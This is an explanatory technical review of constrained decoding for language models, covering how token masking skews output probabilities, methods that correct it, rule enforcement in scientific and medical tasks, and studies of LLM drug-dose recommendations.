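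The same thing happens with rules about totals. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of three-digit binary strings that must contain exactly one 1. Each of the three valid strings should appear a third of the time, but masking produces 100 half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each.

### The exact correction

The mask takes into account whether a token can lead to a valid text, but not how likely that is. Let $h(s)$ be the survival probability of $s$, the chance that the model would go on to finish a valid text without any mask. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of the next token is

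$$p(t\mid s,\text{valid})=p(t\mid s)\,\frac{h(st)}{h(s)}$$

where $st$ is the text with the new token added. In the example, a string that starts with 0 survives only if four more zeros follow, which has a probability of 1/16. A string that starts with 1 always survives. Before the first digit, the survival probability is 17/32. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore

$$\frac12\times\frac{1/16}{17/32}=\frac{1}{17}$$

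Alpay and Senturk prove that masking gives the correct probabilities at a given position only if the model is equally likely to complete a valid text after each permitted token. Their example shows that having the same number of valid endings after each token is not enough. A model starts with "a" 60 percent of the time and with "b" 40 percent of the time, and each has one valid ending. The model produces that ending 10 percent of the time after "a" but only 1 percent of the time after "b". Among valid texts, "b" should therefore come first 6.25 percent of the time, but masking leaves it at 40 percent.

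### Why nobody computes it exactly

Pachet and Roy prove that calculating survival probabilities is #P-hard. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains counting problems, such as counting how many of the 243 exam timetables break no rule. Counting the solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist.

Their proof reuses the model that ends its text right after a row of $m$ random zeros and ones only if the row satisfies a logical formula. Suppose the rule is that the text must end at that point. If $N$ of the $2^m$ possible rows satisfy the formula, the survival probability before the first digit is

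$$h=\frac{N}{2^m}$$

For example, a formula on three binary digits might require the first or second to be 1, and the third to be 1 whenever the first is. Four of the eight possible strings satisfy it (010, 011, 101 and 111), so $h$ is 4/8. Multiplying $h$ by 8 gives the number of solutions. A fast way to calculate $h$ for every model would therefore let us count the solutions of any formula quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

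The calculation can be hard even when the rule is simple, since the rule in this proof only fixes the length of the text. The difficulty comes from the model, whose last choice can depend on everything it has already written. Filling a gap before a fixed ending is hard for the same reason.

Rules that concern only the opening words remain easy to handle, because the software can settle those words first and then let the model continue. Exact calculation is also possible for a finite-state Markov model, a simpler model in which the next token depends on one of a limited number of states. If a parser with a fixed number of states can check the rule, a program can add up the probabilities of all valid endings state by state. Özgü and colleagues describe several correction methods that train a Markov model of this kind to imitate the language model, then use its survival probabilities as estimates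 of the language model's.

Filtering also gives exactly the right probabilities, and it does not require $h$. It is practical only if valid texts are common enough. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write test scripts for a database program, and only 2 of 500 satisfied the grammar.

### Effects on the answers

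A skewed distribution doesn't necessarily lead to more wrong answers. Since $Z$ is never greater than 1, masking can't make any valid text less probable. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that masking never lowers the chance of the correct answer, provided that the answer satisfies the rule and that the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. Among the 17 strings, for example, 10110 has a probability of 1/32 with or without the mask, although masking doesn't raise it to 1/17.

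Experiments have nonetheless produced different results on how much masking hurts performance. Lee and colleagues tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles with four output formats. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison on competition mathematics with older models.

| Accuracy | No format requested | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
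|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of six models | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Reddy and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| Reddy and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that asking for a format causes most of the damage, while Reddy and colleagues conclude that the mask causes most of it. Differences between the formats probably explain much of this disagreement. The formats that Lee and colleagues tested include a field for reasoning before the answer. The JSON format that Reddy and colleagues use as an illustration has only an answer field, so the mask prevents the model from reasoning first.

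One of their examples supports this explanation. A model under the mask was asked for $x$ in 3(2x − 1) = 81 and answered 27. The correct answer is 14, but 27 is the value of 2x − 1, which the model would have written as an intermediate step without the mask. Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here, because the mask removes the reasoning as well as the invalid answers.

Masking helped when Nguyen and colleagues applied it only to the final answer and left the reasoning unconstrained. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of four names. Requiring exactly four letters raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 86.8 to 89.9 percent. Across their tests, rules of this kind produced gains of up to 17.4 percent. But such rules also give the model some information about the answer, which a pure format rule doesn't.

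In Lee and colleagues' tests, the penalty had almost disappeared in some newer commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with enforced JSON than with no format. GPT-5.4 nano also coped well with JSON, but its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 percentage points when the software enforced XML, another data format. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered JSON but not other grammars.

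### Reasoning before formatting

In Reddy and colleagues' remedy, draft-conditioned decoding, the model writes a draft without constraints, then writes the formatted answer under a mask with the draft in view. This raised average accuracy across six models and four sets of problems from 32.9 to 43.5 percent. On grade-school mathematics, the smallest model improved from 15.2 to 39.0 percent and the largest from 86.4 to 95.2 percent. A smaller model can do the formatting. When a model with 7 billion parameters wrote the draft and one with 1.5 billion formatted it, the pair was more accurate than a model with 14 billion that worked under the mask throughout. On competition mathematics, however, the largest model rose only from 47.6 to 58.6 percent, recovering 11 of the 28 points it had lost under the mask.

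Reddy and colleagues attribute the losses to low values of $Z$. If the model is about to write "The answer is" and the grammar requires a brace, $Z$ is close to zero and the mask changes the model's probabilities drastically. The draft makes the brace more likely. But a small $Z$ does not by itself skew the choice among valid texts. If every valid text starts with a brace, the exact correction would also force the brace and would probably still produce 27. The draft more likely helps because the model has already worked out the answer.

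Lee and colleagues also had models answer freely and then reformat their answers. Compared with writing in the format directly, this improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Letting the model reason privately before writing the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11. Reformatting roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that uses fewer tokens, in which the software turns on the mask only when the model is about to stop, for a short final answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens in their tests.

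### Going back to an earlier token

A draft doesn't help when the model could produce a good valid answer but the mask leads it into a dead end. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine learning library. A programmer needs the rank of a matrix, but their version of PyTorch has removed the function `matrix_rank` and replaced it with `linalg.matrix_rank`.

| Function | Exists | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
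|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | no | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The mask permits the token "matrix" because `matrix_power` starts with it, and the model generates it 60 percent of the time. The model then gives "rank" a probability of 99.59 percent, but the mask blocks it. Almost all the remaining probability is on "power", and `matrix_power` computes something else.

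Li and colleagues' method, AdapTrack, backtracks in such cases. When it finds that "rank" is invalid, it lowers its estimate of the survival probability after "matrix". Under the new estimate, "matrix" should have had a probability of 0.55 percent instead of 60.46 percent. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9 percent, and otherwise deletes it and chooses another token.

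In one test, models had to name functions that had moved to a new place in TensorFlow, a similar library. With greedy decoding, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave the right name in 6.0 percent of cases without a mask, 11.0 percent with one and 50.6 percent with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files that used these functions, the corresponding figures for StarCoder2 7B were 15.9, 29.8 and 41.4 percent. Both models are small and fairly old, but libraries keep changing after a model's training ends, so newer models can have the same problem.

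### Replacing whole texts

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues correct the probabilities with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that repeatedly proposes a change to a sample and accepts or rejects it. The software generates a text $x$ under the mask and then a second text $y$ as a possible replacement. In the simplest version, it accepts $y$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{W(y)}{W(x)}\right)$$

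In the 17-string example, $W$ is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for the others. The software always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move to it only one time in sixteen. The probability of 00000 starts at 50 percent, falls to about 10 percent after three rounds, and is almost exactly 1/17 after ten. Other versions keep the beginning of the current text and regenerate only the rest. Every proposal is valid, so the software can stop at any time and return a valid text.

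After ten rounds on a set of programming problems, the three versions had reduced the distance to the correct distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, to between a fifth and a half of what masking alone gave. This divergence is zero when two distributions are the same.

The researchers then used the method to generate starting inputs for automated tests of a database program, where varied inputs matter more than one best answer. Within an hour, tests that began from masked texts reached 28.3 percent of the program's branches (the alternative paths its code can take), and those that began from the corrected texts reached 33.7 percent. The version with the best coverage was not the one closest to the correct distribution, so a closer match does not always make the texts more useful. Each round can also take as much computation as generating a new text.

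### Estimating survival from the parser

SHIM, proposed by Özgü and colleagues, does most of its computation in advance. For each grammar, the language model writes 1,000 texts without a mask, and a parser marks each as valid or invalid. A small statistical model then learns to estimate the survival probability from the parser's state and the next token. During generation, the software multiplies each permitted token's probability by this estimate and rescales the results.

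They tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for logical expressions. On their scale, the 17-string example has a divergence of 0.47.

| Method | Average divergence | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, which learns from its own earlier dead ends | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |

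On three of four database queries, the version with logistic regression followed the model's own probabilities more closely than masking did, and on the fourth it followed them less closely. Under the full query grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single text, while SHIM needed a few seconds. Özgü and colleagues did not measure whether the expressions and queries were correct.

### When plain masking is enough

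A mask can do little harm to a model that already writes valid text almost every time. If 99.5 percent of the model's texts are valid without a mask, the software has to intervene in only one text in 200. Several of the newest models in Cai and colleagues' test wrote valid SMILES strings at about this rate. With greedy decoding, the mask never changes a text that would have been valid without it.

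Even with the same model, some grammars need more correction than others. In Özgü and colleagues' tests, the divergence under plain masking ranged from 0.006, which left almost nothing to correct, to 0.522.

For general programming, the benefit of AdapTrack over masking was also modest. With a grammar that checked types, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B solved 64.2 percent of one set of problems under a mask and 69.2 percent with AdapTrack, while StarCoder2 went from 37.1 to 37.7 percent. On another set, StarCoder2 did best with no mask, solving 56.7 percent, compared with 52.1 percent under the mask and 54.4 percent with AdapTrack. Li and colleagues attribute this to limitations of the type checker. If the type checker rejects correct code, the mask blocks that code, and correcting the probabilities cannot restore it.

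## Enforcing scientific rules during generation

A grammar can't determine which cancer stage fits a patient, because that depends on a medical rule and on facts in the patient's record. To enforce such a rule while a model writes, software has to apply it to what the model has already written.

### Three layers of rules

*Scientific Knowledge-driven Decoding Constraints Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SciDC, a method that uses two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from 2024, reads a document of expert knowledge and turns its rules into a program. A smaller model, such as Qwen3-14B, then answers each question while the program constrains its output. A hospital can run the smaller model on its own machines, so patient data can stay there.

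The top layer of rules fixes the order of the steps, for example by making the model assess the lymph nodes before it gives a stage. The middle layer checks conditions that link several parts of an answer, and makes the model rewrite any part that conflicts with the others. The bottom layer is a mask that restricts the output to a list of options or a number format. The top layer can do harm if the steps are badly chosen. Nguyen and colleagues found that forcing a model through set reasoning steps helps only when the steps are good.

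### From a staging guideline to a blocked token

Doctors describe a cancer with three codes: T for the tumour's size and extent, N for spread to lymph nodes and M for spread to distant organs. In thyroid cancer, N1a means the cancer has spread only to nodes in the centre of the neck, and N1b means it has spread to nodes in zones I to V, which are mostly at the sides.

SciDC's program first has the model choose the location of the affected nodes from a fixed list of answers. An if-statement then sets the options for the next question. If the answer includes any of zones I to V, the only option left is N1b. Once the model has written "N1", the software sets the probability of "a" to zero, whatever probability the model assigned it.

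In one case, Qwen3-14B alone hesitated for a long time and then chose N1a when the guideline required N1b. SciDC prevented this mistake, but its program guarantees only that the staging code agrees with the model's own answer about the nodes. If the model misreads the record and reports only central nodes, the program blocks the correct code.

### Results on three tasks

Ma and colleagues tested SciDC on 458 industrial recipes that needed a higher share of plasticiser, 200 synthetic records of thyroid cancer patients, and 201 molecules for which the model had to propose a reaction that makes them. All the models in the table had the expert knowledge in their prompts.

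| Share of answers | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B with SciDC | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe follows the guidelines | 50.9% | 75.5% | 92.3% |
| Recipe meets the target | 50.4% | 68.3% | 92.2% |
| Stage is complete and reasonable | 79.7% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Stage is correct | 72.0% | 79.5% | 94.5% |
| Reaction is valid | 78.1% | 100% | 64.7% |
| First proposal matches the known reaction | 31.8% | 41.3% | 31.8% |

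With SciDC, every assigned stage was valid, but one in five was still wrong for the patient. Its perfect validity on reactions comes from a library of 25,214 reaction templates, since a program that used the templates without a language model also reached 100 percent. That program found the known reaction 31.8 percent of the time. ChemDFM, a chemistry model with 8 billion parameters, found it 54.4 percent of the time with SciDC and 6.0 percent without.

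A quarter of the recipes still broke the guidelines, so SciDC did not always enforce all of them. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, SciDC raised the share of recipes that followed the guidelines by 28 percentage points, but the share that met the target rose by only 0.4 points. Incomplete enforcement could be worse than none. When Ma and colleagues removed any one of the three layers, Qwen3-14B met the target in 24 to 39 percent of cases, compared with 50.4 percent with no layers.

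On a small number of real patient records, SciDC raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 33.5 to 45.1 percent, and further adjustments by professionals brought it above 70 percent. Answers took about three times as long. GPT-5 did better on recipes and staging without enforced rules, so the case for SciDC is strongest where data must stay on site.

### Wrong rules and exceptions

Human raters gave five of Claude's first drafts of the staging program an average of 4.6 out of 5 for correctness. Some drafts had errors in the patterns that define permitted text, and others prompted the model directly for a code instead of the underlying fact. Up to two rounds of expert review raised the score to 5.0. However, the expert reads only Claude's description of the program and could miss places where the program does something different.

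One such description assigns T1a to tumours "smaller than 1cm" within the thyroid. The official staging system also assigns T1a to tumours of exactly 1 cm. If the code followed the description literally, it would block the right answer for every patient with a 1 cm tumour. A model without the mask might get some of these cases right, but with the mask it would get them all wrong, however many times it tried.

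Suppose a model is right 72 percent of the time without a rule, and that with the rule enforced it is right in 80 percent of ordinary cases but never in exceptions to the rule. Enforcing the rule then raises overall accuracy only if exceptions make up less than 10 percent of cases, because 80 percent of 90 percent is 72 percent.

A missing rule can also make an answer invalid. In one failed recipe, the plasticiser's share rose from 3.1 to 4.76 percent to satisfy a concentration rule, but the other ingredients' shares stayed the same, so the total exceeded 100 percent. Nobody had specified that the shares must add up to 100 percent. Ma and colleagues conclude that developers have to state even the most basic physical constraints.

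The instructions for writing the program add another risk. If an answer still breaks a middle-layer rule after five attempts, the program fills in the first permitted options. The result obeys the rule but no longer reflects the model's reading of the case. Returning no answer would be safer.

When a rule has known exceptions, software can make rule-breaking answers less likely instead of forbidding them. If it divides the weight of every rule-breaking answer by ten, an exception that the model gave a 30 percent probability drops to 4 percent, but one at 90 percent drops only to 47 percent. *MedRule-KG* (2025) combines this kind of soft guidance with a strict check of the finished answer, on 90 biomedical tasks such as toxicity screening.

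### Keeping several partial texts

Some checks, such as running a program, are too slow to apply to every possible next token. Sequential Monte Carlo applies them to a few partial texts instead. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) proposed steering language models with this method in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) extended it to slow checks in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*.

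The software usually keeps ten partial texts, each with a weight that starts at 1. It extends every text by one token under a grammar mask, then multiplies the text's weight by

$$Z(s)\,\frac{\phi(st)}{\phi(s)}$$

Here $Z(s)$ is again the total probability of the permitted tokens after text $s$, and $\phi$ is the score from the slow check, computed before and after adding token $t$. For a hard constraint, $\phi$ is 1 or 0, and for a preference it can take other values. When the weights become very uneven, the software draws ten new texts from the old ones in proportion to their weights. This copies promising texts and drops weak ones, and generation then continues.

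The factor $Z(s)$ corrects the distortion that masking causes. In the example with 17 valid strings, masking makes half of the generated strings start with 0. Each later digit halves the weight of those strings, so their share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and finally the correct 1/17, apart from chance variation.

Loula and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. One was Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a robot arm stacks blocks. The model was given a plan and had to state its goal in a formal language. The larger model was Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller one had 1 billion parameters, except on the Python task, where the larger was a 70-billion-parameter Llama and the smaller had 8 billion parameters.

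| Task | Slow check | Larger model alone | With mask | With full method | Smaller model with full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld goals | Simulate the plan | 6.3% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 12.5% |
| Python for data analysis | Run the unfinished program | 21.3% | – | 40.7% | 28.5% |
| Database queries | Match columns to tables | 53.1% | 55.9% | 62.0% | 34.8% |
| Molecules (drug-likeness, 0 to 1) | Test the unfinished SMILES string | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

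The smaller model with the full method beat the larger model with only a mask on every task except database queries, though for Python the larger model ran without a mask. The comparison is fairly even, since ten texts from a model an eighth of the size take roughly as much computation as one from the larger model. The larger model also improved with the full method, and it outperformed the smaller one on all four tasks when both used it. These models are old, and a strong current one may gain less.

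The source of the improvement varied by task. In Blocksworld, combining the grammar, corrected weights and resampling reached 40.1 percent without the simulation. For molecules, the same combination scored only 0.21, so the slow check was essential. Using 50 texts instead of 10 raised the Blocksworld result to 61.1 percent but made almost no difference for database queries. The slow checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

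Like the grammar mask, a hard slow check guarantees that any text the software returns has passed it, because a text that fails gets a weight of zero. The software may therefore end up with no text at all. The checks also cover only part of what makes an answer correct. A Blocksworld goal that leaves out some of the blocks can pass the simulation, and a query can use the right columns to answer the wrong question.

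### Statistical programs

A program in PyMC, a statistical modelling library, specifies which parameter values are plausible in advance (the prior) and how the parameters relate to the data (the likelihood). PyMC then samples values that fit. In *RefineStat*, Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025) had language models with up to 8 billion parameters write such programs under two kinds of control.

While the model writes, software checks six properties of each statement, including whether the distribution exists, whether its parameters have the right names and whether their values are in range. PyMC renamed its standard deviation parameter from `sd` to `sigma`, so if the model writes `sd`, the software goes back to that point and samples again.

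When a program runs, seven diagnostics check its results, including whether separate runs of the sampler agree. If fewer than five pass, the model rewrites the likelihood. If the program still fails after two such attempts, the model rewrites the prior. RefineStat keeps the passing program with the best estimated predictions for new data.

At a temperature of 0.3, 11 percent of programs ran successfully without constraints, 21 percent with a grammar mask and 50 percent with RefineStat. RefineStat used about twice as many tokens as unconstrained generation. The parameter check was the most useful of those Kanda and colleagues tested, and accounted for 14.5 percentage points.

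RefineStat is designed to guarantee the six properties, but the model sometimes repeats code that the software has already rejected, and some programs reach the limit on attempts before they are complete. RefineStat favours programs that pass the seven diagnostics but allows two failures. On one data set, programs from a small DeepSeek model passed an average of five diagnostics, with 102 warnings that the sampler had failed to follow the distribution accurately.

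Some wrong programs can pass the six checks. For example, Kanda and colleagues mention models that write `sigma**2`, the variance, where PyMC expects the standard deviation. The variance is also positive, so it is in range and has the right type.

Rewriting a program can also change which data it predicts. In an example with falcon counts, one version predicts the count `C` and another predicts the count `N`. Kanda and colleagues present this as useful exploration, but predictive scores are not comparable between programs that predict different data.

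### Diffusion models and strict formats

A diffusion language model typically starts with blank positions and fills in many at a time over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that finishes strict JSON in two or three rounds, because it can fill in the predictable parts all at once.

This makes diffusion models fast, but not necessarily better at following rules. In *Inference-Time Feedback for Reasoning Controllability in Diffusion Language Models*, Barbour and Zhan (2026) gave both kinds of model 50 scientific planning tasks with a fixed format. For two models with 8 billion parameters, the table shows the share of outputs that met each rule before and after the models criticised and revised their own work.

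| Rule | Left-to-right | Diffusion | Left-to-right, revised | Diffusion, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All headings present | 56% | 66% | 28% | 76% |
| Right number of bullet points | 50% | 58% | 26% | 58% |
| End marker present | 56% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| No repetition | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Barbour and Zhan conclude that diffusion models tend to preserve the overall structure better, but the evidence for this is weak. Before revision, the lead on headings is five outputs out of 50, which could easily be chance. Three models with 0.6 billion parameters, two of them diffusion models, all scored 32 percent. The models also ran at different temperatures, 0.7 for the left-to-right model and zero for the diffusion model. Software added the end marker wherever it was missing, so the perfect scores for it don't measure the models' performance.

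The prompt only made the model more likely to follow these rules. Enforcing them in a diffusion model requires a different method, because an ordinary mask assumes that the text to the left is complete. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang, 2026) uses the fact that the model gives separate probabilities for each position in each round. Software can therefore calculate the exact total probability of all valid combinations, which is usually impractical for a left-to-right model. This method guarantees that the output follows any rule that a parser with a fixed number of states can check.

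Grammars that allow brackets nested to any depth need a more powerful method. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) reports that earlier methods for these grammars could accept a token that left no valid way to finish the text, and it proposes a method that keeps a valid ending possible. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) instead steers a diffusion model towards valid text. The output satisfied the rules 68 to 96 percent of the time, so it still needs a checker.

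## Drug doses and treatment protocols

Prescribing a drug takes both calculation and judgement. Converting milligrams a day into milligrams per kilogram an hour has one right answer, but specialists can disagree about how much antibiotic a patient with failing kidneys needs. For common treatments, hospitals often replace some of the judgement with a protocol, which sets the dose according to the patient's test results.

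### Three patients with kidney failure

Healthy kidneys remove many antibiotics from the blood. When the kidneys fail, ordinary doses can build up to a toxic level. But dialysis also removes some of the drug, so too cautious a dose can leave the infection untreated. Between July and September 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues tested how six freely available systems handle this problem (*User Beware*, 2026). Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

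The study used three invented patients: a woman of 25 whose kidneys had stopped producing urine, a boy of 11 on continuous dialysis, and a girl of 2 whose dialysis ran at a very high rate to remove ammonia. The woman and the boy needed the antibiotic cefepime, and the girl needed meropenem. Six investigators agreed on suitable doses from the medical literature, then each gave all three cases to every system. An answer counted as full agreement if its daily dose, interval and infusion time matched the investigators', and as partial agreement if only the daily dose matched.

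The table also shows agreement with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. To measure variation, one investigator per system entered each prompt three times in fresh browser sessions. Variation is the gap between the highest and lowest daily dose, as a percentage of the lowest.

| System | Agreement with the literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average variation | Answers that admitted uncertainty |
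|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% | 9 of 18 |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% | 1 of 18 |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% | 6 of 18 |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% | 18 of 18 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% | 6 of 18 |

The largest variation was 1,000 percent, meaning the highest dose was eleven times the lowest for the same patient. A temperature of zero would remove most of this variation, but free chat services generally don't offer that setting.

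Answers from OpenEvidence, which specialises in medical literature, agreed with the investigators most often, although none used an equation for how the body processes a drug. ChatGPT used such equations in 15 of its 18 answers. OpenEvidence probably did better because it found published doses for similar patients. All its answers cited real and relevant sources. Expressions of uncertainty were a poor guide to the quality of answers. Claude's answers always included them and Copilot's almost never did, but the two models' answers agreed with the literature equally often.

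With only three cases, the ranking could easily change in a larger study. Hambrick and colleagues also did not test paid versions.

### One right conversion, several defensible doses

The girl weighed 10 kg and had a body surface of 0.3 square metres. The prompt gave her dialysis rate as 8,000 millilitres an hour for a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres. In one run, Claude correctly converted this to her own size:

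$$8000\times\frac{0.3}{1.73}\approx 1390\ \text{mL/h}$$

The model then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day as a continuous infusion, and gave the rate as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. Dividing the daily dose by 24 gives 13 to 17 mg per hour, but the model did not also divide by the patient's weight. The correct rate is 1.3 to 1.7 mg per kilogram per hour.

The investigators' consensus was 80 to 120 mg per kilogram a day, or 800 to 1,200 mg for this girl. Claude's answer gave a daily dose that was at most half of that. The same answer also gave an hourly figure, and a nurse who set the pump to it would give her 3,120 to 4,080 mg a day, at least two and a half times the upper end of the consensus.

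A checker could catch the conversion error without medical knowledge by multiplying the hourly figure by the weight and by 24, then comparing the result with the daily dose. This check would not detect that 320 mg is too little.

Choosing the dose is a different kind of problem, because the highest dose in the experts' range for this girl is 50 percent above the lowest. Claude's agreement also depends on the reference standard, dropping from 69.3 percent against the investigators' reading of the literature to 27.7 percent against Lexicomp. A low score in the table may therefore partly reflect disagreement between experts.

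Some answers were still well outside what experts would accept. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who produced no urine. Hambrick and colleagues consider that dose potentially toxic, and too much cefepime can harm the nervous system. A hospital could therefore make the highest and lowest acceptable doses hard constraints and let a clinician choose a dose within that range.

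Hambrick and colleagues argue that language models imitate texts containing calculations of how a drug moves through the body, rather than doing the calculations themselves. Their results only partly support this, since they judged that 95 percent of the answers that used pharmacokinetic equations used them appropriately. The more serious weakness was that the recommended dose did not always follow from the calculation, even when the calculation was correct. They suggest that models should help clinicians find and use trusted dosing references instead of making up their own recommendations.

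### A protocol for anaemia

Many patients on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, have anaemia. They have too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, partly because damaged kidneys make too little of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Doctors treat them with darbepoetin, which acts like this hormone, and intravenous iron. Each dose takes effect slowly, so frequent dose changes can make haemoglobin swing above and below its target.

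*A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework* (Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2025) describes AnemiaCare HD, a GPT-based system from the Mayo Clinic that applies one institution's anaemia protocol. It needs six inputs: the haemoglobin level, how fast it is changing, whether it is rising or falling, the current weekly dose of darbepoetin, transferrin saturation (the percentage of the blood's iron-carrying capacity in use) and ferritin (a protein that indicates how much iron the body has stored).

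The main rules for darbepoetin are as follows, with haemoglobin in grams per decilitre.

| Haemoglobin | Recent change | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9.0 | Slow fall | Increase the dose |
| Below 9.0 | Fall of more than 0.5 a week | Notify the clinician |
| Below 9.0 | Rise of more than 1.0 a week | Stop, and ask a kidney specialist to review |
| 9.0–10.7 | Slow fall | Increase the dose slightly |
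| 9.0–10.7 | Rise of 0.6 or more a week | Pause |
| 10.8–12.0 | Any | Reduce or pause |
| Above 12.5 | Any | Stop |

The darbepoetin dose may change at most once every two weeks, in fixed steps such as 10 micrograms. If haemoglobin rises by more than 1.0 within two weeks, the patient stops taking the drug until haemoglobin is back on target, then restarts at a dose 25 to 50 percent lower.

AnemiaCare HD gives no recommendation if an input is missing, outside a set range or inconsistent with the others. Haemoglobin, for instance, must be between 5 and 15 g/dL. If someone enters 87 because their laboratory reports grams per litre, the system prompts them to clarify. It would accept 11.7 typed in place of 8.7, because 11.7 is also plausible.

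The answer must follow a template with fields for darbepoetin, iron, timing and safety notes, and each field allows only a limited set of entries. If the model recommends something the protocol doesn't support, the system outputs a request for a clinician's review instead. It is unclear whether separate software enforces these rules or the prompt only instructs the model to follow them. Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues describe the main change between their two tests as a redesign of the prompt, and a prompt alone can't guarantee that a model will follow the rules.

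The sample patient has a haemoglobin level of 8.7, falling by 0.3 a week, a transferrin saturation of 18 percent, a ferritin level of 150 nanograms per millilitre and a weekly darbepoetin dose of 40 micrograms. The haemoglobin is below 9.0 and falling slowly, so the system raises the darbepoetin dose by 10 micrograms. Both iron measures are low, so it also starts a course of five 200 mg iron infusions. The output includes a safety note for the clinician to watch for a rapid fall in haemoglobin and to measure ferritin again after the course.

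The model followed the protocol exactly in 96 of 300 simulated cases (32 percent) when the prompt was loosely worded. It sometimes continued darbepoetin when haemoglobin was above 12.5, or recommended iron for patients who already had far too much. When the prompt included the rules, the model followed the protocol in all of another 300 cases.

The improvement is real, but the comparison exaggerates the model's original weakness. Even a clinically reasonable dose counted as a failure if it differed from the protocol, and a model can't reliably guess one institution's exact thresholds. Two kidney specialists rated the answers without being told which prompt had produced them, but they could probably tell from the format.

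### Combinations without a rule

The rules for iron depend on transferrin saturation and ferritin together. The next table applies the paper's rules to every combination of the ranges used to generate its cases.

| Transferrin saturation | Ferritin below 200 | 200–800 | 801–1,200 | Above 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 200 mg, five times | no rule | no rule | Stop |
| 20–29% | no rule | 100 mg weekly | 100 mg every 4 weeks | Stop |
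| 30–35% | no rule | no rule | 100 mg every 4 weeks | Stop |
| Above 35% | no rule | no rule | Stop | Stop |

Seven of the sixteen combinations have no rule. Some of these gaps may mean that the patient needs no iron, for instance when transferrin saturation is above 35 percent. That assumption is much less safe for a patient with a saturation of 18 percent and a ferritin of 500. This patient has little iron circulating in the blood but some in storage, which is common in dialysis patients because inflammation raises ferritin. If the sample patient's ferritin were 500 instead of 150, the rules would still raise the darbepoetin dose but would not determine whether to give iron.

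The institution's full protocol may fill these gaps, or the system may refer such patients to a clinician. Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues say that their cases covered the whole protocol, but they do not explain what counted as a correct answer for these combinations. The darbepoetin rules have a smaller gap, between 12.0 and 12.5.

The system can't determine from the six inputs whether a dose change breaks the two-week limit, because none of them gives the date of the last change. A patient whose dose went up last week and one whose dose has been stable for months can have identical inputs. The system can still tell the clinician to wait two weeks before the next change.

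### Zero failures in 300 cases

A perfect score on a limited number of cases does not show that a system never fails. If it fails in a share $p$ of cases, the chance that it passes 300 independent cases is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the usual upper limit on the failure rate:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 percent. At that rate, a clinic that requested one recommendation a month for each of 200 patients would get about 24 wrong ones a year. The upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

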